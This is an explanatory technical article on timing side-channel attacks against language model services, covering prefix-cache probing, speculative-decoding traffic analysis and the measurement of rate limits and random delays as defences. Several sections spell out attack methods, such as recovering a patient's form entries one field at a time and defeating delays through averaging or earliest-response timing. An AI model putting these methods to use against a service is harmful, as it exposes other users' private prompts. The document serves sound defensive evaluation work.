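# Rate limits and random response delays as defences against timing attacks on language model services

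## How response times leak information, and what the two defences do

A timing attack is an attempt to learn a secret from how long a computation takes. Services built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, are open to timing attacks because they answer some prompts faster than others, and the difference can depend on what other people have asked or on what the answer contains. An attacker who measures response times can sometimes tell that somebody recently submitted a particular document, or what an encrypted conversation is about, without seeing any of the text. Two commonly suggested defences are to limit how many requests each client may send and to add a random delay to every response. Neither requires changing the model. How much they help depends on a few quantities that an operator can measure or set, which come from how the service produces an answer.

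### From prompt to first token

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The service first runs the whole prompt through the model in a stage called prefill. For each token, prefill computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer. Decoding then produces the rest one at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Prefill time therefore grows with the length of the prompt, and decoding time with the length of the answer.

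Most chat services stream their answers: they send each token, or each small group of tokens, as soon as it exists, so that the user can start reading. (Without streaming, the user waits for the complete answer.) Streaming gives anyone who is watching two things to time. One is the time to first token, which runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer. The other is the series of pauses between later tokens. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, write the total time for an answer of $N$ tokens as

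$$T = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i$$

where TTFT is the time to first token and $\text{ITL}_i$ is the pause before token $i$. The first term mostly reflects queueing and prefill, and the pauses mostly reflect decoding.

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) splits the time to first token into time spent on the network and at the service's gateway, time spent waiting in a queue, and time the model spends computing. Only the computing time depends directly on whether the service has seen the text before. The other two vary with traffic, and an attacker has to separate the effect of previously seen text from that variation.

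### Why speed depends on content

Language model services save money and answer faster by skipping some of the work. How much they skip can differ between prompts of the same length, so response times can reveal more about a prompt than its length. Three of these shortcuts are relevant to timing attacks.

A prefix cache stores the keys and values that prefill has computed for the beginning of a prompt. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values until they diverge. The service can reuse the stored part and compute only the rest. A request is a cache hit if its beginning is already stored and a cache miss if it isn't. The match has to start at the first token, so a paragraph that appears in two prompts can't be reused if the text before it differs. Serving software compares text in blocks,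 which are 16 tokens long in the widely used open-source engine vLLM, so a hit covers a whole number of blocks.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the time a cache hit saves from first principles. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per prompt token. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a miss takes at least 0.045 milliseconds (ms) per token. On a hit, the chip only loads the stored keys and values from memory, which takes about 0.00035 ms per token. At this rate, a hit on a 1,000-token prefix saves about 45 ms.

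Semantic caches reuse whole answers. The service converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with those of stored questions, and returns the old answer if the similarity passes a threshold. In an example from Song and colleagues, "recommend a comedy movie" can receive the answer stored for "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". The model doesn't run when there is a hit, so the answer comes back in milliseconds, while a miss can take seconds. A semantic cache hit is less specific than a prefix cache hit, because it shows only that somebody asked a similar question, not that they sent the same words.

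The third shortcut, speculative decoding, speeds up the writing of the answer. As Carlini and Nasr (2024) describe in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once, which is much quicker than writing them itself. The service keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the large model rejects, then continues from there. The answer therefore comes faster where the next tokens are easy for the small model to predict, as after "1 + 2 =", than where they are hard, as after "log(53.5) =".

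*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that speculative decoding makes generation two to five times faster, and names Google and Cerebras among the companies that have adopted it. The paper also notes that a successful draft releases several tokens together, so the sizes and timing of the network packets follow a pattern that depends on the user's prompt.

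### The prober and the network observer

Caches hold traces of earlier requests, possibly from other users, while the timing of speculative decoding reflects the current conversation, so the two leaks attract different kinds of attackers.

A prober sends their own requests to the service and times the responses. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) built a medical consultation service for their experiments in *InputSnatch*. Patients fill in a form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and chief complaint. The service inserts the entries into a fixed prompt, always in the same order. A prober who wants to know whether a 33-year-old man with diabetes has used the service recently can submit a form with exactly those entries. If another patient's form began the same way, more of the prober's request is already in the prefix cache and the first token arrives sooner. The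 prober can also guess one field at a time, trying different ages until one matches, then keeping that age and guessing the next entry. This replaces an impossible search over whole forms with a series of small ones. It does not reveal who the patient was, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, although an unusual enough combination of entries might.

Attackers have fewer opportunities than they did in 2024. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao) reports that an audit of 17 commercial services found 7 that shared cached text between users, and that providers afterwards restricted sharing to a single account. But one account can serve many people. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) points to relays and resellers that pass all their customers' requests through one account. Ordinary applications can do the same. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent every user's upload to the model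 under the developer's account, and one user could then find out which documents another had uploaded. That would be a serious leak for a law firm working on an unannounced merger, even if every document were public.

A network observer times the encrypted packets of someone else's conversation and sends nothing to the service during the attack. The observer might be an internet provider, a government agency or a person on the same café Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the words but not the time, direction or size of each packet. In Carlini and Nasr's attack, the observer first queried the model many times with known prompts and trained a classifier on the pauses between packets. The observer then recorded the pauses in a victim's conversation and used the classifier to identify which kind of prompt fitted them best. This distinguished topics such as medical advice and coding help on open-source systems,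 where more than 90% of the conversations assigned to a topic belonged to it.

Later attacks use packet sizes as well as timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on traffic from 28 commercial models to distinguish conversations about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. For most of the models, the classifiers made few mistakes. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six categories with a mean accuracy of 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. A real eavesdropper would probably be less accurate, because the researchers ran the models on their own server and their observer knew the six categories in advance. Random delays don't hide packet sizes, since they change only when packets leave.

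### Timing gap, noise and number of measurements

In every attack described so far, the attacker tries to tell two cases apart, such as a cache hit from a miss or a medical question from a coding one. How well the attacker can do this depends on three quantities.

The timing gap is the average difference in response time between the two cases. In the 1,000-token example above, it is about 45 ms. It grows with the length of the cached text and the size of the model, and it also depends on the hardware.

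The noise is the variation in response time that is unrelated to the secret. NVIDIA's developer guide *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* lists network latency, batching (a request may have to wait while the service assembles a group to process together) and calls to outside tools as sources. Measurements in *CacheSolidarity* (2026) show that on a busy server, queueing and batching can take up so much of the time to first token that hits look as slow as misses. The same service may therefore leak when it is quiet and appear safe when it is busy, and a prober can choose when to measure. A common measure of noise is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single measurement from the average.

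More measurements help an attacker because noise lengthens some response times and shortens others, so an average over many is more accurate than a single measurement. A network observer gets measurements simply by watching the victim's traffic, and a 150-token answer, the length Carlini and Nasr used, contains up to 149 pauses to measure.

A prober has a harder time repeating a measurement, because the first probe for a text leaves that text in the cache, and a second identical probe then hits whether or not anyone else had sent it. Sun and Xiao call this cache pollution in *Isonomy*, and found that sending several probes at almost the same moment does not avoid it. The prober has to flush the cache, usually by flooding it with unrelated text, and then wait for the victim to send the secret again. However, one probe can also affect the timing of other requests that the attacker has queued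 behind it, so a single probe can provide more than one measurement.

### One-shot advantage

To compare defences it helps to have one number for how much an attacker learns. The one-shot advantage, which Sun and Xiao use in *Where the Savings Go*, is that number for a prober who gets a single probe per secret:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{answers “cached”} \mid \text{cached}) - P(\text{answers “cached”} \mid \text{not cached})$$

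Suppose a prober tests 100 texts that are in the cache and 100 that are not, and answers "cached" for 88 of the first group and 10 of the second. The prober's advantage is the first rate minus the second, 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78. Song and colleagues report these rates for a classifier that detects cache hits on single tokens without repeated measurements. A prober who learns nothing has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. Because the second rate is subtracted, a prober who answers "cached" every time scores only 1 − 1 = 0. If the two cases are equally likely, a prober with an advantage of $\varepsilon$ is correct with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, or 89% in this example.

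In practice the cases are rarely equally likely, because most guesses are wrong. If only one candidate in 100 is in the cache, the same prober will average 9.9 false alarms and 0.88 true detections per 100 candidates, so a "cached" result is right only about 8% of the time. A prober with a high advantage therefore can't always trust a single hit. Song and colleagues also took ten measurements per token and counted the votes, which raised the detection rate to 99% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.3%. With the same one-in-100 odds, a "cached" result would then be right about 77% of the time.

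The advantage depends on the gap and the noise through their ratio. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both cases, and the gap is $\Delta$, the prober's best rule is to answer "cached" whenever the response is faster than the midpoint between the two averages. The advantage from one measurement is then

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A gap of 45 ms with noise of 30 ms gives an advantage of 0.55. The same gap with noise of 300 ms gives 0.06.

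### What a rate limit and a random delay change

A rate limit caps how many measurements a prober can make before cached text expires, which takes from about five minutes to 24 hours at the providers whose documentation Sun and Xiao read. If a secret stays in the cache for five minutes and an account may send 60 requests a minute, the prober has at most 300 requests from that account to find it, including any needed to flush the cache. The protection depends on the prober's rate budget, which is the total requests and total tokens allowed across all their accounts. A rate limit doesn't make the timing of each response any less informative. It does almost nothing against a network observer, because the victim sends the requests. The observer needs to send some queries to train a classifier, but can spread them over weeks.

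An injected delay is a random wait that the service adds before releasing a response or part of one, which makes response times noisier. Suppose hits take 150 ms on average and misses 195 ms, with noise of 30 ms, and the service holds every response for a random time between 0 and 200 ms. Both averages rise by 100 ms, to 250 and 295 ms, so the gap is still 45 ms. But the spread of the response times roughly doubles, and the advantage from one measurement falls from 0.55 to about 0.22. Honest users also wait an extra 100 ms on average, more than twice the 45 ms that a cache hit saves them.

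Neither defence removes the timing gap. A rate limit restricts how many measurements an attacker can take, and a random delay makes each one less informative. An attacker can partly make up for the delay by taking more measurements unless a rate limit prevents it, which is a reasonable argument for using the two together. Whether the combination is strong enough depends on how many measurements the limit allows and how much the delay varies relative to the timing gap.

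The paper that put both defences forward for shared caches did not supply those numbers. Zheng and colleagues published *InputSnatch* in November 2024 as an attack paper, and its suggestions for defence take up a short passage near the end. The first is to give each user a separate cache, which does remove the gap between users but also gives up the savings from sharing. Next comes rate limiting, to impede the rapid probing that their attack needs, with a warning that the limit must leave room for legitimate use. Finally they propose to make the timing harder to analyse, either by making all responses take equally long or by injecting random delays, and to turn off streaming. (Turning off streaming would not achieve much by itself. A prober can ask for an answer of one token, and the total time is then the time to first token.)

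Zheng and colleagues support obscuring the timing by citing its success against a different kind of attack, which reconstructs a neural network's design from how long it runs. They did not test their own attack on a language model service with added delays. To make their attack realistic, they limited it to 5,000 requests a minute, a figure taken from one of OpenAI's customer tiers. They applied this limit together with limits on memory and time, so the results cannot show the effect of the rate limit alone. They do not recommend a particular request limit or specify how long the random delays would have to be.

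## Measuring the leak before adding a defence

An injected delay has to be large relative to the timing gap, and both the gap and the noise differ from one service to the next. An operator can measure them by collecting response times for requests that hit the cache and requests that miss it, comparing the two distributions, and repeating the comparison under realistic traffic. Collecting the samples is harder than it sounds, because a request intended as a miss can hit the cache unnoticed, and one intended as a hit can miss. (For a network observer, recordings of encrypted traffic from two kinds of conversation take the place of hits and misses.)

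### Collecting hits and misses

For the audit mentioned above, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*) tested 17 commercial services using only ordinary customer accounts. They measured the time to first token by requesting one-token answers. More than half of the services also returned their own timing with the response, often in an undocumented header, and this timing excludes network delay.

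To produce a miss, Gu and colleagues sent 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenisers split into 5,000 tokens. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below $10^{-25}$, so the cache could not already hold a useful match. To produce a hit, they sent a new random prompt from a victim account. They then used an attacker account to send a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and timed this second request. They collected 250 response times of each kind in random order, so that a busy period would affect both samples about equally.

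Using new text in every trial prevents cache pollution. Testers who reuse prompts have to wait for old entries to expire. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a study of how much caching saves on commercial services, the wait between test conditions was more than 24 hours.

A timing difference means different things depending on who owns the two accounts. If one user owns both, it shows only that the service caches prompts. If the accounts belong to two users in the same organisation, it shows that colleagues share a cache. If they belong to unrelated organisations, it shows that everyone shares one. Gu and colleagues tested these cases in order and stopped testing a service once they found no caching.

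They also varied how often the victim sent the prompt before the attacker's turn: once, 5 times or 25 times. A large service may spread requests over many servers with separate caches. A single victim request then fills only one cache, and the attacker's request will usually reach a different server. A test with 25 victim requests per trial used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at 2024 prices, so the expense would deter few operators or attackers.

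### What the p-value guarantees

Gu and colleagues compared the samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time $t$, let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of the hit sample with response times of at most $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for the miss sample. The test looks for the cut-off at which the two shares differ most:

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

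The p-value is the probability of a $D$ at least this large if the victim's request had no effect on the attacker's timing. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the p-value was below $10^{-8}$, and used an even lower threshold when they ran several tests on one service. If a service had no shared cache, such a test would falsely detect one less than once in 100 million attempts. That strictness makes sense for outsiders who intend to name companies, but it doesn't prevent them from missing a real leak. A high p-value can mean that there is no leak or that the test was too weak to find it.

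$D$ is also useful in its own right. An attacker who answers "cached" whenever a response arrives within $t$ does so with probability $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ when the text is cached and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ when it isn't. $D$ is therefore the one-shot advantage of the best cut-off for that sample. (It slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve on new data, because the test picks the cut-off after seeing the results.) With $n$ measurements of each kind, the p-value is roughly

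$$p \approx e^{-nD^2}$$

With 250 measurements of each kind, $D$ has to reach about 0.27 before the p-value falls below $10^{-8}$, so the test would usually miss a leak that gives a prober an advantage of 0.2. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 at this threshold would take roughly 1,840 measurements of each kind. For an operator testing their own service, a missed leak is worse than a false alarm, so they could reasonably accept a threshold of 0.01. The same 250 measurements would then detect an advantage of about 0.14.

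### The shared caches of 2024

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of those 8, unrelated customers shared a cache. The table gives the results for these seven, with $D$ calculated from the published p-values. The timings come from the client, except at Replicate, where only the server's own timing was available.

| Service and model | Victim requests per trial | p-value | $D$ |
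|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1 | $8.6 \times 10^{-150}$ | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | $5.3 \times 10^{-74}$ | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | $7.5 \times 10^{-38}$ | 0.57 |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ | 0.43 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.41 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | $9.0 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.38 |
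| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.30 |

At Replicate, every hit in the sample was faster than every miss. At Fireworks, using the server's own timing raises $D$ from 0.38 to 0.52, which suggests how much the network obscured the difference between hits and misses. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts text into numbers for search, the p-value was 0.41 with one victim request and 0.20 with five, so a tester who stopped at five would have found no evidence of sharing.

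For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the audit found cache sharing within an organisation but not between organisations, which matched both companies' documentation. It found no timing difference at DeepSeek, although the token counts returned with each response confirmed that cache hits had occurred. A cache hit therefore doesn't always produce a measurable timing gap.

Gu and colleagues varied prompt length on three services. Attackers could distinguish cache hits from misses about equally well with any prompt longer than roughly 1,000 tokens, but their accuracy fell to chance as prompts became very short. An operator should therefore test at the lengths of the texts they need to protect.

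### Where providers draw the boundary now

The audit describes the services as they were in 2024. Gu and colleagues informed the affected providers that October, and at least five made changes. Provider documentation in late 2026 describes narrower sharing, and anyone relying on a provider today should check the current version.

OpenAI does not share caches between organisations or across data-processing regions. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide, each workspace within an organisation has its own cache on Anthropic's API, while on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the whole organisation shares one. Google Cloud's *context cache overview* says that caches are separated by project, and Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation says that they are separated by Azure subscription. Fireworks' *prompt caching* page says that each account on its serverless service has a separate cache,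 partly to prevent timing attacks. On a dedicated deployment, all requests share a cache by default. Fireworks acknowledges that this carries a minor risk of timing attacks, and lets customers separate their users with an isolation key.

None of these boundaries separates people who share one account through a relay. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, repeated the audit at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Requests sent directly to these providers from different accounts did not share a cache. Fahey then sent requests from different accounts at OpenRouter, a large relay, and found that they shared a cache at all three providers.

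Timing alone would have revealed only one of these cases, Fireworks, where the p-value was $4.1 \times 10^{-15}$. At Groq the p-value was 0.0017, well above the threshold for significance, yet the token counts returned with the responses showed a cache hit on every cross-account probe. At OpenAI the token counts showed hits on 4.8% of probes, too few to change the distribution of response times much.

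Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) later found in *KeyPooling* that one OpenRouter customer could read cache entries left by another for 12 of 28 model labels. In their four-request test, one account sends a long random prompt, a second account sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated prompt. If the service reports cached tokens for the second and third requests only, the accounts share a cache. If it reports them only for the third, caching worked but the second account couldn't reach the entry. If it reports none for either request, the cache may never have stored the prompt, so the trial can't show whether the accounts are isolated. The fourth request detects a service that reports cached tokens for everything.

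### Measuring the gap on a server

Unlike an outside auditor, a model's operator can check on the server whether each request hit the cache. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, did this while developing a defence called KVGov. The server ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on an A100 chip using vLLM 0.26.0. Addagada took 50 measurements each of hits and misses at two prefix lengths.

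| Shared prefix | Miss | Hit | Timing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,119 tokens | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms | 116.8 ms |
| 1,447 tokens | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms | 65.4 ms |

The rough estimate in the previous section, 0.045 ms per token for a model and chip like these, predicts gaps of about 95 and 65 ms, so the measurements are plausible. In the measurements, shortening the prefix by about a third cut the gap by nearly half. The gap can be far larger on slower hardware. Addagada measured 1,861 ms for a miss and 173 ms for a hit on an Apple M4 computer running a smaller model, with a prefix of only 781 tokens.

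The main risk in such an experiment is that the cache serves some of the requests meant to miss it. The two averages then move closer together, and a leaking service looks safe. To prevent this, Addagada began every miss request with unique text and set conditions in advance that a run had to meet before its results counted. The most important condition was a cache hit rate below 5% across the miss sample, as measured by vLLM's own counter. The actual rate was 0.7%.

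Another check compared the average miss time with the speed of the A100 chip. If the time had been too short for the chip to process the whole prompt, some of the prompt would have had to come from the cache. The measured time implied that the chip was working at 69% of its peak rate, which is possible. A rate above 100% would have disqualified the run. Addagada also required two separate blocks of measurements to agree, and they differed by 1.14%.

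These are averages recorded inside the server, so they give the size of the gap but not the noise a prober would face. Addagada counts a hit-to-miss ratio below 0.40 as a breach, and both prefixes fall below it, at 0.22 and 0.37. The ratio is a poor guide to risk by itself because it leaves out the noise. The relative saving is also often smaller when measured from outside the server. In *Don't Break the Cache*, caching reduced the time to first token by 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for GPT-4o, compared with 63% and 78% on Addagada's server. The models and prompts differed, so only the general contrast is informative.

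### Repeating the measurement under load

An operator should repeat the test with other traffic on the server, because load affects both the gap and the noise. Sun and Xiao did this in *Where the Savings Go* by replaying a public record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service on a vLLM server with an L40S chip. Skipping the prefill of a 1,024-token text saves about 68 ms there, but with the server at a quarter to half of its capacity, the median response times for hits and misses differed by only 1 to 16 ms in one run, while the standard deviation was 43 to 91 ms. Even the largest gap combined with the smallest standard deviation gives an advantage of only about 0.15 under the bell-curve formula. The measured advantage ranged from −0.03, which is no better than guessing, to 0.19 across three runs.

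The extra noise is unsurprising, but the gap had also shrunk. This is probably because vLLM processes a batch of requests in each step and releases first tokens at the end of the step. A probe that skips half its work may still finish in the same step as one that does all of it. Longer texts span more steps, and for a 4,096-token text the advantage from the probe's own timing was still 0.79 to 0.97.

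Heavy traffic can also make a leak look smaller by filling the cache. With the server at three quarters of its capacity and the cache nearly full, the victim's text was no longer in the cache in 26% to 32% of the trials intended as hits. The operator should therefore check the hit rates of both the hit and miss samples, to avoid mistaking a shortage of memory for a successful defence.

The measurement on an idle server is the safer basis for choosing a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. The measurement under load shows how often an attack would succeed in normal use and whether honest users would notice an added delay.

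### Recording everything the attacker can observe

The low advantage for 1,024-token texts came from timing the probe alone. Under the same traffic, Sun and Xiao also timed listener requests that the attacker had queued around the probe, and these revealed whether the text was cached with an advantage of at least 0.98. An operator who timed only the probe would have concluded that ordinary traffic hid the leak. Sun and Xiao recommend that an evaluation cover every later request from all of the attacker's accounts, and that it report the advantage from a single probe per secret.

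The record should also include anything else the service returns, such as headers, error codes and charges. The most important item is the count of cached tokens, which OpenAI and Anthropic both report with each response so that customers can check their bills. If users share a cache, an attacker can use this count to detect a hit without timing anything, and adding delays won't hide it. Operators who resell access should check whether their service passes the count on to users.

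The results should include one-shot advantage alongside the average difference because averages can hide a clear signal. Gu and colleagues sent one prompt 25 times to OpenAI's embedding model and published the server's response times. Six responses took 32 to 39 ms and were evidently cache hits. The other 19 took 76 to 280 ms, presumably because they reached servers that had not stored the prompt. The fast responses averaged 35 ms and the slow ones 112 ms, a gap of 77 ms. But the average of all 25 was 94 ms, so a tester who treated them all as hits and compared them with ordinary misses would record a gap of about 18 ms. A delay chosen to hide 18 ms would be about a quarter of the size needed, and an attacker who saw a 35 ms response would still have good reason to believe it was a hit.

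## How many repeated measurements cancel a random delay

An operator who has measured the timing gap and the noise can calculate how many measurements an attacker needs to detect the gap despite a random delay. The calculation assumes that the attacker can repeat a measurement freely and that each response gets an independent delay. These assumptions fit a network observer better than a prober, because a prober's measurements change the cache.

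### Averaging

Suppose hits and misses differ by $\Delta$ on average, and a single response time has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both cases. The injected delay is unrelated to the natural noise, so their squared standard deviations add up:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{natural}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{injected}}^2$$

An attacker who averages $n$ independent measurements keeps the full gap but reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the attacker also knows how long hits and misses take on average with the delay included, which a prober can learn beforehand by timing random text of their own. They answer "cached" if their average falls below the midpoint between these two levels, and go wrong only if noise pushes it more than $\Delta/2$ towards the other level. The probability of that is

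$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is nearly true for a few dozen measurements even if the delays themselves have another shape. Since $\Phi(-1.645)$ is 0.05, an attacker who accepts a 5% error rate either way needs

$$n = \frac{(2 \times 1.645)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 10.8\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

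measurements, which give an advantage of 0.90.

In the earlier example, the gap was 45 ms and the natural noise 30 ms, so the attacker needs about 5 measurements without any defence. Adding a random delay drawn evenly between 0 and 200 ms, which has a standard deviation of 58 ms (the width divided by $\sqrt{12}$), raises the number to about 23. A delay between 0 and 2,000 ms raises it to about 1,790, but makes honest users wait an extra second on average. Once the injected delay is much larger than the natural noise, multiplying the delay by ten multiplies the number of measurements an averaging attacker needs by a hundred.

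Attackers often need an error rate below 5%. If one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a "cached" result with a 5% error rate is right only 16% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% makes it right 91% of the time and takes about $38\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ measurements, only three and a half times as many as for 5%. An attacker who recovers a text piece by piece also needs the lower rate, because each guess builds on the last. The probability of making 100 correct decisions in a row is 0.6% with a 5% error rate and 90% with a 0.1% error rate.

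Operators want an attacker's accuracy to be much worse than 95%. To limit the advantage from $n$ averaged measurements to 0.1, they need a total standard deviation of about $4\Delta\sqrt{n}$. For the 116.8 ms gap that Addagada measured with a 2,119-token prefix, this is about 465 ms against a single measurement, 1.5 seconds against ten and 4.6 seconds against a hundred.

### Earlier systems that relied on noise

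Designers of secure computers tried to hide timing with noise long before language models existed. *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (Hu, 1991) describes work on the VAX security kernel, which kept programs with different security clearances apart on one machine. A malicious program with access to secrets could still signal to another by either flooding the shared memory bus or leaving it idle in each millisecond. The receiver timed its own bus requests and could read more than 1,000 bits a second. Fuzzy time makes every clock available to a program noisy (Hu, 1992). The kernel delayed timer signals and the completion of input and output until the next tick of a random clock, which ticked every 20 ms on average.

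Hu's team then attacked their own system and achieved less than ten bits a second. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray objected in 1993 that such a test gives only a lower bound on the channel's speed, since a better attack might exist. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second. Gray's objection also applies to random delays on a language model service, which may look stronger than they are if the operator tests them only against an attacker who averages measurements.

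Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which brought timing attacks to wide attention, showed that the time a computer takes over private-key operations can reveal the key. Kocher also considered random delays as a defence, and noted that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 measurements to break a system whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 ms. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise about 100 times larger, so the attacker needs about 10 million. Kocher thought this was probably more than most attackers could gather, but still not an adequate margin for cryptography. The delay would also slow every operation by several seconds.

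Network noise is also a weak defence. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, extracted private keys from a web server on their local network. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, designed filters that reduce the effect of network noise, and measured events with an accuracy of 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and 100 nanoseconds on a local network. The gap of 116.8 ms is more than a thousand times the coarsest of these figures, so an operator shouldn't count on network noise to hide it.

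Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013), in *BREACH*, considered a similar defence that randomises page size instead of response time. Their attack recovers a secret from an encrypted web page by watching its compressed size. The attacker makes the victim's browser request a page that repeats a guess, and the compressed page is slightly smaller if the guess matches part of the secret. A site can add a random amount of filler to each page, but the attacker can request the page $N$ times and average the sizes, and the error in the average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Gluck and colleagues concluded that filler makes the attack only slightly longer.

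### The shape of the delay

The number of measurements an attacker needs when averaging depends on the random delay only through its standard deviation. An attacker who knows the delay's distribution can often use fewer measurements by taking the fastest response instead of the average.

This calculation uses the 116.8 ms gap between hits and misses, adds delays with a standard deviation of 500 ms and ignores all other noise. An attacker who averages measurements needs $10.8 \times 500^2/116.8^2$, or about 198 of them. But a delay can only postpone a response, so no miss can arrive before an undelayed miss would. A hit delayed by less than 116.8 ms does arrive before then, and one such response proves that the text was cached. The attacker can therefore repeat the measurement until a response arrives that early, and answer "not cached" if none does. This method produces no false alarms and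 overlooks a hit only if every delay was longer than the gap.

Exponential delays, which are usually short and occasionally very long, make this easy. If their mean is $\mu$, each one exceeds the gap with probability $e^{-\Delta/\mu}$, and all $n$ do with probability $e^{-n\Delta/\mu}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\mu \ln 20}{\Delta} = \frac{500 \times 3.0}{116.8} \approx 13$$

If delays are distributed uniformly between 0 and $W$, the attacker overlooks a hit with probability $(1-\Delta/W)^n$. A standard deviation of 500 ms requires a $W$ of 1,732 ms, and the attacker then needs about 43 measurements. In both cases the number of measurements grows roughly in proportion to the delay rather than its square, so this attacker needs only about ten times as many measurements when the delay is ten times as long.

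Gaussian delays, which follow a bell curve, can't be centred on zero, because half of them would be negative and a service can't send an answer before it exists. If the software replaces negative delays with zero, at least half of all responses are sent immediately and the attacker needs only four measurements. The operator has to centre the curve above zero and draw a new value whenever a delay is still negative. Centring it three standard deviations above zero works well, but it makes the average delay 1.5 seconds.

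| Delay with a standard deviation of about 500 ms | Average delay | Measurements, averaging | Measurements, earliest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 500 ms | 198 | 13 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1,732 ms | 866 ms | 198 | 43 |
| Gaussian around 1,500 ms, negative values redrawn | 1,500 ms | 196 | about 2,000 |

The shapes delay honest users by different average amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at the same average delay. Degabriele (2021), in *Hiding the Lengths of Encrypted Messages via Gaussian Padding*, did this for filler that hides message lengths, which poses the same mathematical problem. Degabriele showed that uniform filler is among the worst choices when the attacker sees several messages. An earlier analysis had found it close to the best possible choice, but assumed the attacker sees only one message.

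Degabriele distinguishes observations that settle the question from those that only make one answer likelier. The attacker needs just one observation of the first kind, so at first their chance of success grows in proportion to the number of measurements. Evidence of the second kind accumulates more slowly, with the square root of that number. Two overlapping uniform distributions differ only at their ends, where every observation is decisive, while two truncated Gaussian distributions differ mostly in the middle. In a simulated version of the BREACH attack with an average of 200 bytes of filler, an attacker facing uniform filler always succeeded after 76,883 messages. Against Gaussian filler, the attacker succeeded 0.26% of the time with 7.68 million messages.

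That comparison involves differences much smaller than the filler, and the result doesn't hold for every cache. Suppose the average delay is 500 ms, either uniform between 0 and 1,000 ms or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 167 ms. With a gap of 10 ms, the attacker needs about 300 measurements against uniform delays, using the earliest response, and about 3,000 against Gaussian delays, using the average. With a gap of 116.8 ms, the attacker needs 25 against uniform delays and 22 against Gaussian ones, so Gaussian delays no longer protect better. If the attacker gets only one measurement, uniform delays protect better, leaving the attacker an advantage of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for exponential delays and 0.27 for Gaussian ones. Before choosing the shape of the delay distribution, an operator therefore needs to know how often an attacker can repeat a measurement.

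In *Time is NOT on Your Side* (2012), Schinzel tested uniform random delays by adding them to recorded response times. The recordings contained a million response times for each of 20 processing times, measured on an idle computer with its network cable unplugged. With delays of up to 1 ms, the box test, a method designed for noisy timing data, detected a difference of about 0.3 ms from 16 measurements. With delays of up to 10 ms, 16 measurements were enough to detect a difference of 2.6 ms. The averaging formula gives 8 and 13 measurements for these two cases, which is reasonably close to 16.

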